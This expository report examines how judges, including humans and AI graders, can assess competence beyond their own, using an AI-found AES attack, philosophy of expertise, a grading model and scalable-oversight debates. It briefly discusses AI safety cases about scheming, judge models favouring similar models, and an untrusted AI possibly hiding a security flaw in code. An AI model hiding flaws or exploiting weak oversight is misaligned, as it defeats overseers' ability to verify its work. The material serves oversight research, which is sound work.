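# Limits on judging competence that exceeds the judge's own

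## What it means to judge someone more able than yourself

People regularly have to assess the competence of someone who knows more than they do. Patients rate surgeons, club chess players comment on grandmasters' games, and a growing number of people assess AI systems that outperform them at the task being assessed. In this report, the judge is the person or AI model making the assessment, and the target is the person or system being assessed. The judge's task is difficult because recognising good work often takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Psychologists also use this idea to explain the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who do badly at a task overestimate how well they did.

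Outsiders can easily recognise only some excellent work. But a judge who can't tell whether a particular answer is right may still know quite reliably which of two experts to ask. These differences matter to patients judging their doctors and to researchers who work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker judge evaluate the work of a stronger AI system.

### A case from cryptography

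The cipher AES-128 scrambles data in ten successive rounds. Nobody can break it in practice, so cryptographers gauge its strength by attacking weaker versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on a seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, from 2013. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an attacker would need about 2^105 specially prepared blocks of text, all encrypted under one key, and streaming that much data at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. The attack therefore threatens no one, but nobody can run it to check whether it works either.

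Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, two security researchers at Anthropic who are not experts in cryptography, had to assess the model's idea. In rough outline, the old attack tried all 256 possible values of one byte of the secret key and looked up the data resulting from each in a huge precomputed table. The model found a way to compute a fingerprint of the data that is the same whatever the value of that byte, so one lookup replaces 256. Computing the fingerprint takes a lot of computation itself, and the model had to find several more shortcuts to keep the gain.

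In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini describe how they decided whether to believe this. They proved that the fingerprint does not depend on the missing byte. They ran the whole attack on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. On the full-size seven-round cipher, they planted 50 random keys and recovered all 50, but with two kinds of help that a real attacker wouldn't have. They supplied the one table entry that ought to match, and they used the key to pick out a rare pair of messages that an attacker would have to find among the 2^105. They also proved a theorem about false matches in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The theorem covers the complete fingerprint, but the attack stores only a 13-byte piece of it, so they rely on measurements for the actual rate of false matches.

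Each of these checks covers only part of the attack. The two researchers eventually believed the result, with good reason, but this took them nearly a month, while the model had found the attack in about a week.

The same model also found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and this result was easy to judge. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) notes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that the attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The researcher who supervised the HAWK work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography either. So in both cases a non-specialist was judging specialist work, and the kind of work made one judgment much harder than the other.

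### What the judge wants to know

Whether the AES attack is correct is only one of the things that someone might want to know about it, or about the model that found it. People tend to run together four tasks:

- telling good work from bad;
- ranking two targets who are both better than the judge;
- estimating how far above the judge a target stands;
- deciding whether one particular answer is correct.

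A judge may be able to tell that two people are more able than the judge, but not which of them is better or how good they are. Suppose a teacher could answer twelve of the twenty questions on a test unaided, and a colleague with the solutions reports that two candidates each got all twenty right. The teacher now knows that both candidates are good, and better than the teacher at this. But the teacher can't tell which is stronger, or whether either could have answered twenty much harder questions, because both got the highest possible score.

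People can sometimes rank others more able than themselves even when they can't judge them in most other ways. A spectator who doesn't know the rules of chess can correctly rank two grandmasters by looking up their Elo ratings, which are computed from game results alone, but couldn't tell whether any single move was a blunder.

The ability to judge a single answer is even more separate from the ability to do the other tasks. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the standard example of multiplying two 1000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the two primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. A person with no training in number theory could therefore confirm an answer that no living mathematician can find, without knowing how the solver found it or what else the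 solver is good at. Conversely, a patient may know that a doctor's diagnoses are right nineteen times out of twenty but be unable to tell whether today's is right.

Work can also be correct without being important. Green considers the AES attack a small advance and the HAWK attack a meaningful one, because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard and now very likely won't. Nasr and Carlini spent a month checking whether the AES attack works, but judging how much it matters as cryptanalysis requires something closer to Green's knowledge of the field.

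### How the judge can find out

Most real judgments mix several methods, but there are four basic routes.

A judge can work out an answer and compare the target's answer with it. This fails when the target is right and the judge is wrong, because the judge then counts a correct answer as a mistake. Nasr and Carlini could not use this method because they had no attack of their own to compare with the model's.

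A judge can check the work directly without first solving the problem, but how well this goes depends heavily on the problem. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of both extremes. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some claims are far easier to make than to test. Anybody can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli, for example, but it would take years to find out whether it does people any good.

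Direct checking fails when it requires more work than the judge can do. It can also fail without the judge noticing, when the judge checks something narrower than what the target claimed. As Green points out about Lean, the computer checks the proof, but the proof's value depends on how someone formulated the theorem, and it often takes a human expert to see whether that formulation is the right one. A judge can usually confirm a flaw once somebody has pointed to it, but confirming that a long program or argument has no flaws is harder because the judge has no particular place to look.

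The third route is to infer competence from visible cues such as confidence, fluency or a professional layout. This fails when the cues no longer track the skill they are supposed to indicate. In Green's experience, AI models are good at producing real results and much better at producing misleading ones that look real. Confidence can also mislead when a model reports that it found nothing. Claude's early runs on AES ended with flat statements that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher, and a judge who mistook that confidence for knowledge would have called off the search.

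Finally, a judge can rely on results, such as a surgeon's survival figures, or on other people's word, without examining the work itself. Accepting an answer unchecked because the target is thought to know better is deference. Relying on results fails when they come from easier or different tasks, and relying on other people's word fails when they are no better placed than the judge. Nasr and Carlini showed a draft to outside cryptographers, including several who had devised the earlier attacks that the new one extends. It's hard to think of better-placed readers, but commenting on a draft is much less than endorsing every step.

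The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two ways of judging expertise in their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*. According to the reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a judge who relies on a substantive understanding of the subject can judge only people who know less, while one who relies on an understanding of experts can also judge people who know as much or more. This distinction fits the comparison of answers well. It fits direct checking less well, because someone who runs the HAWK attack can examine the work itself with hardly any understanding of the mathematics.

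### Scoring the judge

Scoring a judge's verdicts requires an answer key, an independent record of which answers are correct. Suppose a target answers ten questions, and the judge passes six of the answers and fails four. By those verdicts, the target is right 60 percent of the time. But according to the key, nine answers were right, including three of the four that the judge failed. The target's true score was therefore 90 percent, and the judge was right about seven of the ten answers.

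Someone can sometimes write an answer key for questions beyond everyone's ability by starting with the answer and building the problem from it. Cook's product of two primes is one example. Nasr and Carlini did the same when they chose a secret at random, hid it, and counted how often the attack recovered it. In other cases the key comes from the eventual outcome, such as whether a patient recovers. Much expert work allows neither method, so the key is the opinion of better experts, including any errors they make.

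Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If three surgeons have true success rates of 70, 80 and 90 percent and a patient guesses 40, 50 and 60, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every guess is 30 points too low. A judge's guesses can therefore correlate highly with the true values and still be far from them. They can also rank the best people in the wrong order. If five students have true scores of 10, 20, 30, 90 and 95 and a judge guesses 10, 20, 30, 95 and 90, the top two are reversed but the correlation is still 0.996, because nearly all of it comes from telling the weak students from the strong ones.

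Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are wrong one time in twenty, and who can therefore be 95 percent confident in the next one. Claiming 99 percent would be overconfident. But a judge can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a target is right nine times in ten, a judge who says "90 percent" about every answer is perfectly calibrated.

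### Safety cases

In AI, judgments of this kind are particularly important in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965, and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. One common form is the inability argument, which holds that a system cannot cause a certain harm because it lacks the skill. Anyone who accepts such an argument is accepting an estimate of the limits of the system's competence.

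People who make or review a safety case have to judge many things, including which harms it covers, whether the tests would have brought out the skill if the system had it, and how much doubt remains. In one such case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case did not define "severe harm", so the outside reviewers had to supply their own definition. Expert opinion can also be part of the evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "expert-driven" evidence as a family alongside empirical tests and field data.

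Confidence in the whole depends on people's confidence in each part, and small doubts about the parts accumulate quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case with seven components, treated them as independent, and found that 95 percent confidence in the fragment required about 99.3 percent confidence in every component (0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95).

A decision-maker can rarely reconstruct all of a long case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that decision-makers state their basis for accepting each part. For some parts they will have "direct grasp", meaning they could explain and defend the reasoning themselves. For the rest they may claim "warranted deference", but only if they understand what the part contributes to the argument and can state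 their grounds for trusting the people who produced it.

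## Philosophical arguments on whether a layperson can pick out an expert

A layperson cannot check an expert's work, so anyone who defers to an expert needs other grounds for trusting that person. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether a layperson can have such grounds.

### The true doctor and the false one

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates and Critias try to define temperance. Critias proposes that it is a "science of science", a general knowledge of what we and other people know and don't know. Socrates agrees that this would be a great benefit if it existed, because we could give every task to someone who understood it. He then asks whether a person with only this general knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender.

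In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that a layperson cannot tell a real doctor from a false one. Every science has its own subject, and the subject of medicine is health and disease. Testing a doctor therefore means asking whether what the doctor says and does about health and disease is correct. Nobody can answer that without knowing medicine, so the tester would have to be a doctor too. Socrates concludes that craftsmen can recognise only others in their own craft.

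The weak premise is that only a doctor can find out whether a doctor acted rightly. This is plausible at the moment of treatment but less so a week later, when a patient who doesn't know how the medicine works can still notice that the fever has gone. Socrates considers only a tester who examines the work itself, not one who waits for results or asks other people. Still, fevers often go away untreated and good doctors lose patients, so a single outcome is weak evidence of a doctor's competence.

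Doctors may also be less able to judge each other than the argument implies. If judging a diagnosis takes the knowledge needed to make it, an average doctor should have trouble judging a brilliant colleague's diagnosis that he would never have reached himself. Plato says that a craftsman can recognise a fellow craftsman, but doesn't say whether he can recognise one more skilled than himself.

### Two experts who disagree

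In *Experts* (2001), the epistemologist Alvin Goldman poses a modern form of the problem, in which a novice must decide which of two people to believe when both claim to be experts and they contradict each other. The novice either has no opinions about the subject or isn't confident enough in them to use them, and can't become an expert first. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind, because the layperson lacks the experts' reasons. Goldman accepts that the novice lacks those reasons, but thinks the novice may have other reasons to believe that one expert's case is better, and he considers five possible sources of them.

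A novice can listen to the experts' arguments but lacks the understanding of the subject needed to judge whether the premises are true and support the conclusion. The novice may still be able to see that one expert replies to every objection while the other never does, since this takes only enough understanding to recognise a reply. Goldman counts this as a modest sign of superior expertise. He puts less trust in how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, since a witness can be coached to do both.

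Counting how many other experts agree with each side requires no knowledge of the subject, but it does require knowing how those experts formed their views. Goldman shows why with some probability theory. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. The strength of their joint support for H is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

Suppose the first expert would believe the claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false. The first fraction is then 4, and a novice who started at even odds should now be 80 percent confident. If the second expert is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, the second fraction is also 4, and the novice's confidence should rise to about 94 percent. But if the second expert believes whatever the first does, the second fraction is 1 and the novice should stay at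 80 percent, even if a thousand more such followers agree. The novice should also stay at 80 percent if the second expert follows the first only 40 percent of the time, provided that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that the general principle Goldman draws from this is false and that Goldman's proof of it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic does hold for anyone who would follow the first expert equally often whether that expert was right or wrong, but a novice rarely knows how many of the experts on each side would do so.

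A novice can also use credentials and ratings by other experts without understanding the subject, but must trust whoever awarded them. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement among experts. If the whole profession shares an error, it will award diplomas to people who share it too.

Evidence of bias is often easier for an outsider to get. Goldman cites an analysis of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A reader can take that difference into account without knowing oncology. But it doesn't show that any particular company-funded report is wrong, and evidence of bias doesn't help when both experts have something to gain.

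Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that using them need not be circular, even though somebody has to decide which of the expert's past answers were right, because a statement that outsiders can't assess at one time can be obvious to them at another. In 2000, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed the fault can tell that the engine now starts.

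This directly answers Socrates, and it extends beyond the experts the novice has tested. Once some experts have proved themselves, the novice has reason to trust others whom they train or vouch for. But when the questions are simple, lucky guesses can produce a good record. If 32 people guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions, on average one of them will get all five right. And many novices, such as jurors listening to rival expert witnesses, can't get the record at all. Goldman himself calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

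### Fields where outsiders can read the result

A track record helps a layperson identify an expert only if it includes outcomes the layperson can interpret. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, sorts fields on this basis, calling a field "obvious" if the average adult can tell whether its results are good. Anyone can see whether an axe hit the target or a bridge is still standing. The test can also apply to a whole profession. Most passengers couldn't follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so passengers have reason to trust the profession and the licences it grants.

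Other fields are "subtle", meaning that outsiders can't distinguish good results from bad. Nguyen, who is untrained in number theory, can't tell a good proof in it from mechanically generated garbage. But some subtle fields are connected to obvious ones. Hardly anyone can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and outsiders can see that their reactors work.

A cognitive island is a field that is both subtle and unconnected to any obvious field, so only people with expertise in it can recognise expertise. Nguyen's likeliest candidates are morality and aesthetics, with philosophy as a possible third. An immoral person may not recognise good moral advice, and jazz criticism is unconnected to fields like engineering, since engineers don't rely on critics' verdicts. Socrates' conclusion comes closest to being true on cognitive islands, where a complete novice has no evidence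 for identifying an expert.

### Looking up, across and down

People with some skill are better placed than laypeople to judge expertise, but it's less clear whether they can recognise someone more skilled than themselves. Under Collins and Evans's rule, a technical understanding equips people to judge only those who know less than they do, which implies that they can't.

*Rethinking Expertise*, by Collins and Evans, bases its classification of expertise on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot explain. According to *Transmuted Expertise* (Collins and Weinel, 2011), the only known way to acquire it is sustained contact with people who have it. This suggests that a judge with less expertise than the person being judged lacks part of what is needed to assess the work, and can't get it from reading. Such a judge may easily mistake an expert's unusual but correct decision for a blunder.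 When equals disagree, each thinks the other has made a mistake, and neither has any additional knowledge that would settle it. A judge with more expertise knows what the other person knows and also what that person has missed.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* give peer review as an example of judging downward, yet reviewers are often the author's equals or juniors. They also describe "technical connoisseurship", which comes from experience of judging a skill rather than practising it. For example, an architect who has never laid a tile can still give sound advice about tiling.

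Collins and Evans use the 1969 Moon landing to illustrate judging a claim by an understanding of people and institutions rather than by technical evidence. A government set on faking the landing could also have faked the technical evidence, such as the slow-settling dust. But the Soviet Union had every reason to expose a fraud and never alleged one, and anyone who knows a little about the Cold War can see why that is evidence the landing was real. Such reasoning can establish that a claim is genuine, but it seldom shows which of two competent engineers is better.

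Nguyen considers a sharper form of the problem of looking up. If I judge people by whether they agree with me, every disagreement counts against them, and I could never conclude that anyone is better than I am. Nguyen replies that how two people come to agree is also evidence. Suppose an academic adviser keeps producing arguments I hadn't thought of, and I usually change my mind after considering them, or a friend keeps pointing out details in a painting that I had missed and that turn out to matter. I end up agreeing with them, but they consistently reached the view before I did, which is a reason to rank them above me.

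This seems right, and it is an exception to the rule that people can judge technical skill only in those less skilled than themselves. But it covers only the part of the expert's superiority that the judge can appreciate after an explanation, so the judge can't use it to tell how much more competent the expert is. It also works only if the judge's starting point is roughly sound. Nguyen's example is the enraged racist, who will find a more fanatical racist's arguments illuminating and choose that person as an adviser. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber, and on an island no outside test can interrupt it.

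### Anderson's public signs

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), is much more optimistic about laypeople, at least when it comes to science. She concedes that most of them can't evaluate the research, but argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can work out which scientists to trust.

The method starts by ranking speakers by expertise, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to active researchers and the leaders of the field. The layperson then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or quotations out of context, and of evading criticism. Anderson's example of evasion is someone who insists that no transitional fossils exist, hears a palaeontologist list a series of them leading to modern whales, and repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about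 fossils can tell that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. Finally, the layperson checks whether the trustworthy experts agree. If they don't yet, Anderson advises suspending judgment.

Anderson tries this out on climate change, using only Wikipedia and a simple search. In one survey, 97 percent of actively publishing climatologists thought human activity contributed significantly to global warming. A petition on the other side had 31,072 claimed signatories, of whom only 3,697 claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* contacted 30 of those claiming a relevant doctorate and found one active researcher.

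This shows that the information is easy to find, but not that laypeople would use it well, because the person applying the criteria was a professional philosopher. Anderson acknowledges that many Americans don't use it well. Between 2007 and 2010, the share of Americans who believed that humans had caused global warming fell from 61 to 50 percent. In an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues that Anderson describes, people read about authors with strong academic credentials. When the authors warned of a high climate risk, 89 percent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted them as trustworthy experts, but only 23 percent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 percent. Everyone could see the same credentials, but people discounted them when they disliked the conclusion.

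Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing!*, argues that such criteria fail in just the cases where people need them most. Another difficulty is that the ladder's upper rungs are publications, citations and prizes, which members of a field award to one another, and astrologers could set up the same institutions. A layperson can use the ladder to identify a field's leading figures, but needs some other reason to think that the field produces knowledge. Climate science has many such reasons in its favor, including its links to ordinary physics and its predictions about temperature.

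### Plumbers, pilots and the reach of the argument

A more practical reply to Socrates is that laypeople do find competent experts. They hire plumbers who stop the leak and board planes that land safely, usually without knowing anything about plumbing or flying.

That is good evidence that laypeople can end up with competent experts, but weaker evidence that they are good at judging them. Airlines and regulators choose the pilot, so a passenger only has to trust a system with an excellent safety record. Likewise, if 95 of the 100 licensed plumbers in a town are competent, somebody who picks one at random has a 95 percent chance of getting a competent one. A customer can see that the tap has stopped dripping, but not whether the pipe behind the wall will last another ten years.

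So the sceptical argument fails for plumbing, aviation and bridge-building taken as whole fields, and for subtle sciences on which working technology depends. It is strongest in ethics and the arts, where a novice has no outside test. Other fields fall in between because their tests are slow or hard to interpret. Nguyen calls these "cognitive swamps" and gives high-end finance as an example, since outsiders could hardly check it before the mortgage crash. Medicine, Socrates' own example, has a reliable test when someone has compared large numbers of treated and untreated patients. A single patient who recovers can't tell from that recovery alone whether the treatment worked, and so is still not far from the position Socrates described.

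## A model of grading by comparison with one's own answers

Socrates considered a tester who knows no medicine, but most real judges know something about the subject. Simple arithmetic shows how well a judge with partial knowledge can grade. The model below is only an illustration and uses the crudest method, in which the judge answers the questions and credits the target for every answer that matches the judge's own.

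### Independent errors

Suppose a judge and a target both take a multiple-choice test with k options per question. The judge picks the right answer with probability p and the target with probability q. Whether one gets a question right doesn't depend on whether the other does, and whoever gets it wrong is equally likely to pick any of the k − 1 wrong options.

The target earns credit in two cases. Both may be right, which has probability pq. Or both may be wrong, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and happen to choose the same wrong option, which they do one time in k − 1. The target's expected score is therefore

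pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(k − 1).

This score is linear in q, with a slope of (kp − 1)/(k − 1). The slope is positive whenever the judge does better than guessing (p > 1/k). So the better of two targets gets a higher mark on average, even if both are far better than the judge.

If a judge is right 60 percent of the time on a test of 20 questions with five options each, the slope is one half, and the expected mark is 2 plus half the number of questions the target got right. A target with 4 right answers, the number expected from guessing, gets a mark of 4, and a perfect target gets 12. The real gap of 16 becomes a gap of 8 in the marks, and a judge who trusted them would conclude that the perfect target knows only 60 percent of the answers. With two options per question the gap in marks is even smaller, since a guesser would get 10 and a perfect target still only 12.

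The judge's ranking of targets is much more accurate than the marks. Suppose the perfect target has a rival who misses two questions. Both get the same credit on the other 18, so only those two affect the ranking. On each of them, the judge has a 60 percent chance of being right, which earns credit only for the perfect target, and a 10 percent chance of making the rival's mistake, which earns credit only for the rival. Otherwise neither gets credit. The judge therefore puts the perfect target first 72 percent of the time, ties the two 21 percent of the time and gets the order wrong 7 percent of the time. On a test ten times as long, with a rival who misses 20 questions, the judge would get the order right more than 99 percent of the time.

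In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) simulated such a judge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge for language models. The judge chose the correct answer 60 percent of the time and a random wrong answer the rest of the time, and it ranked the language models almost perfectly.

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this result, which covers any judge who marks answers right or wrong, not only on multiple-choice questions. The judge's error rates must be the same for every target, and the judge must pass correct answers more often than wrong ones. With enough answers, the true ranking can then be recovered from the marks, but the true scores generally can't. In the example above, the judge passes 60 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Anyone who knew those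 two rates could convert the mark of 12 back into 20, but finding them requires an answer key.

With three grades, even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two targets as bad, fair or good, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The first target gets 30 bad, 30 fair and 40 good, an average of 2.1. The second gets 10 bad, 75 fair and 15 good, an average of 2.05. If the judge makes no mistakes, the first target is better. But the grades would fit equally well if the judge mistook half of all bad answers for fair ones. In that case, the first target really gave 60 bad answers and 40 good ones, an average of 1.8, and the second is better, with an average of 1.95.

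### Shared errors

Independence is the weak assumption, because some questions are hard for nearly everyone and many have a tempting wrong answer. Suppose the judge gets the 12 easy questions right and chooses a tempting wrong answer on each of the 8 hard ones. A perfect target matches the judge only on the easy questions and scores 12. A target that gets 16 questions right and gives the same wrong answers as the judge on the other four scores 16. The judge therefore ranks the weaker target first, and a longer test of the same kind wouldn't help.

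| Questions the target got right | Expected mark, independent errors | Mark, same traps as the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 16 | 10 | 16 |
| 18 | 11 | 14 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 |

The traps make the reversal large, but it can happen without them. If the judge missed the same 8 questions by picking wrong options at random, the target with 16 right would match about one of the judge's errors by luck and score 13 on average, still above the perfect target's 12. The ranking depends on the questions where the two targets differ, and it is correct if the judge agrees with the better target more often than with the worse one on those questions.

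Two targets who are both much better than the judge will differ mostly on hard questions, which the judge is least likely to get right. A judge could therefore be good at telling strong targets from weak ones but very bad at ranking the strongest. The psychologist David Dunning argues that people often fail to recognise high competence in others, which is consistent with this model.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, the judge's marks put the targets in exactly the reverse of their true order. This happens when each question has only two options, so everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, and every target is right wherever the judge is right. But when they used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79 percent of MMLU, to grade ten leading language models, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

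In practice, language models' errors overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

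The researchers also used some models' answers as the key for grading others. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, which would also happen if their errors were independent. But the judges also tended to overrate less accurate models. If errors were independent and evenly spread, any model that does better than guessing would get a mark below its true score, so the inflated marks are a sign of shared mistakes.

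Judge models also seem to favour models similar to themselves when they grade answers without an answer key. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between the scores judges gave to models and those models' similarity to the judge. Part of this correlation arises because models similar to the judge also tend to be accurate, but the effect remained after controlling for accuracy.

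A panel of judges would be a good remedy if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 language models. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If the majority's answers had been used as the key, the best model's correct answers would have been marked wrong on at least 6 percent of the questions. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but counting votes did not always identify it.

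A correct answer key helps much more. *No Free Labels* (2025) had language models grade answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and measured their agreement with human graders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-4o chose between a right and a wrong answer using its own answer as the key, agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.14 on questions it couldn't answer itself. A much smaller model with a correct, human-written key could grade better than GPT-4o without one. But slightly wrong keys led judges to reject correct answers, and did more harm than keys taken from unrelated questions.

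### How much expert checking a weaker judge can save

Because experts are expensive, they might check only a small random sample of the answers a judge grades. Suppose the judge passes 70 percent of a target's 10,000 answers. Experts check a random 100 of the 10,000 and find that the judge's pass rate on that sample is 15 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 85 percent. This correction removes the judge's bias on average, but it is imprecise because it comes from only 100 answers.

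Dorner and colleagues asked how many expert labels any such method can save. Their theorem assumes that:

- each answer is simply right or wrong, and so is each of the judge's verdicts;
- experts label a random sample of the answers;
- the estimate has to be unbiased without further assumptions about how the judge errs;
- the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the target's answers are.

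Under these conditions, the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks is at most one half. This squared correlation is also the largest share of expert labels that using the judge can save. If reaching a given precision takes 1,000 expert labels without the judge, it takes at least 500 with the judge, no matter how many answers the judge grades.

For example, suppose a target gets 95 of 100 answers right and the judge gives 95 correct verdicts. In a very favourable case, the judge catches all five of the target's errors and also fails five good answers. Half of the answers it fails are then good, and nobody can tell which half without an expert. This judge saves about 47 percent of the labels. A judge that passes every answer would also be 95 percent accurate but would save no labels.

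The savings are usually smaller. For the target with 16 right answers out of 20, the judge with independent errors would save 16 percent of the labels, and the judge who shares the target's traps would save about 6 percent. If the target is right wherever the judge is right, and the judge passes all of the target's errors, a judge that is more than 50 percent accurate can save at most one ninth of the labels. In experiments on MMLU and on a test of chatbot answers, the savings stayed below the limit of one half except when leading models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The mathematics also applies to human judges, such as crowdworkers whose verdicts are used in place of experts' verdicts.

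The theorem does not rule out a weaker judge ranking stronger targets correctly. The simulated judge with 60 percent accuracy ranked them almost perfectly, but only because its errors were random. Someone who knows that the errors are random can do without most of the expert labels, but finding out whether they are random requires such labels. A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either, because a judge who agrees with them 85 percent of the time could still put a target's score 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, two targets' scores would have to differ by more than 30 points for their order to be reliable.

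### Whether checking is easier than producing

The theorem's last condition fails when judging is much easier than doing the task, as with a filled-in sudoku or a proposed pair of prime factors. Someone can check either of these without having their own answer to compare it with. How far the theorem applies to expert work therefore depends on how much of that work is much easier to judge than to do.

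In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields. He thought this was probably also true of alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. If so, people could leave much of that research to AI systems and concentrate on evaluating the results. Besides formal puzzles, Leike's examples include spectators who can follow a match between players far better than themselves, buyers who can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers who can assess staff in a fraction of the time the work took.

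The most relevant example is peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77 percent of the time. This shows that reviewers detect real differences between papers, but it's weaker evidence than Leike suggests, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Committees can also share errors, as language models do, so their agreement doesn't show that they chose the best papers.

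Leike names several exceptions. It's easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test the contents without a laboratory, and the market is full of poor products. Code from an untrusted AI system may be dangerous to run before someone has reviewed it, and rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

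John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the exceptions are much more common than this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a broad disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano to the single question of whether checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth doesn't believe it is. If it were, delegating work to AI would be workable in general.

In one of Wentworth's counterexamples, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Wentworth also points out that the standard examples of checking being easier than solving come from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so they were selected for being easy to check.

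I think the counterexample is a weaker argument against delegation than it looks, because a judge doesn't have to accept every possible program. The judge can send back any program too tangled to follow and ask for a version that obviously stops, or for a proof that it does.

Wentworth's more practical example is harder to answer. Suppose a company pays a contractor for a large piece of code and wants to know that it works and has no security holes. Stating precisely what the code should do can take as much work as writing it. Failing to find a security hole is only weak evidence that the code is secure, especially if the contractor wanted to hide one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses Instagram as an example of easy checking, since it took engineers years to build but anyone can quickly see whether it works, yet a user who sees photos load learns almost nothing about whether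 the site leaks passwords.

For long programs, Leike suggests in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a second AI point to possible bugs, which a person can confirm more easily than find. This seems right about the bugs the second AI reports, but it leaves open how many bugs both the AI and the person missed. Wentworth adds that people would mostly be unaware of undetectable flaws even if they were common, so seeing few is weak evidence that they are rare. Attackers provide a partial test in software, because they sometimes find security holes that reviewers missed.

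Leike is right that checking often takes far less effort than producing, which makes delegation useful even when the checks are imperfect. But this doesn't make the checks reliable, as Wentworth points out. To get past the limit on expert labels, a judge's verdicts have to be right more often than the target's work is. For example, a reviewer might catch 90 percent of faulty programs and pass 90 percent of sound ones, in a tenth of the time it took to write them. If the target writes 1,000 programs and only 20 are faulty, the reviewer will flag 18 of those and 98 sound ones. The same reviewer would be very useful with a target who got half the programs wrong.

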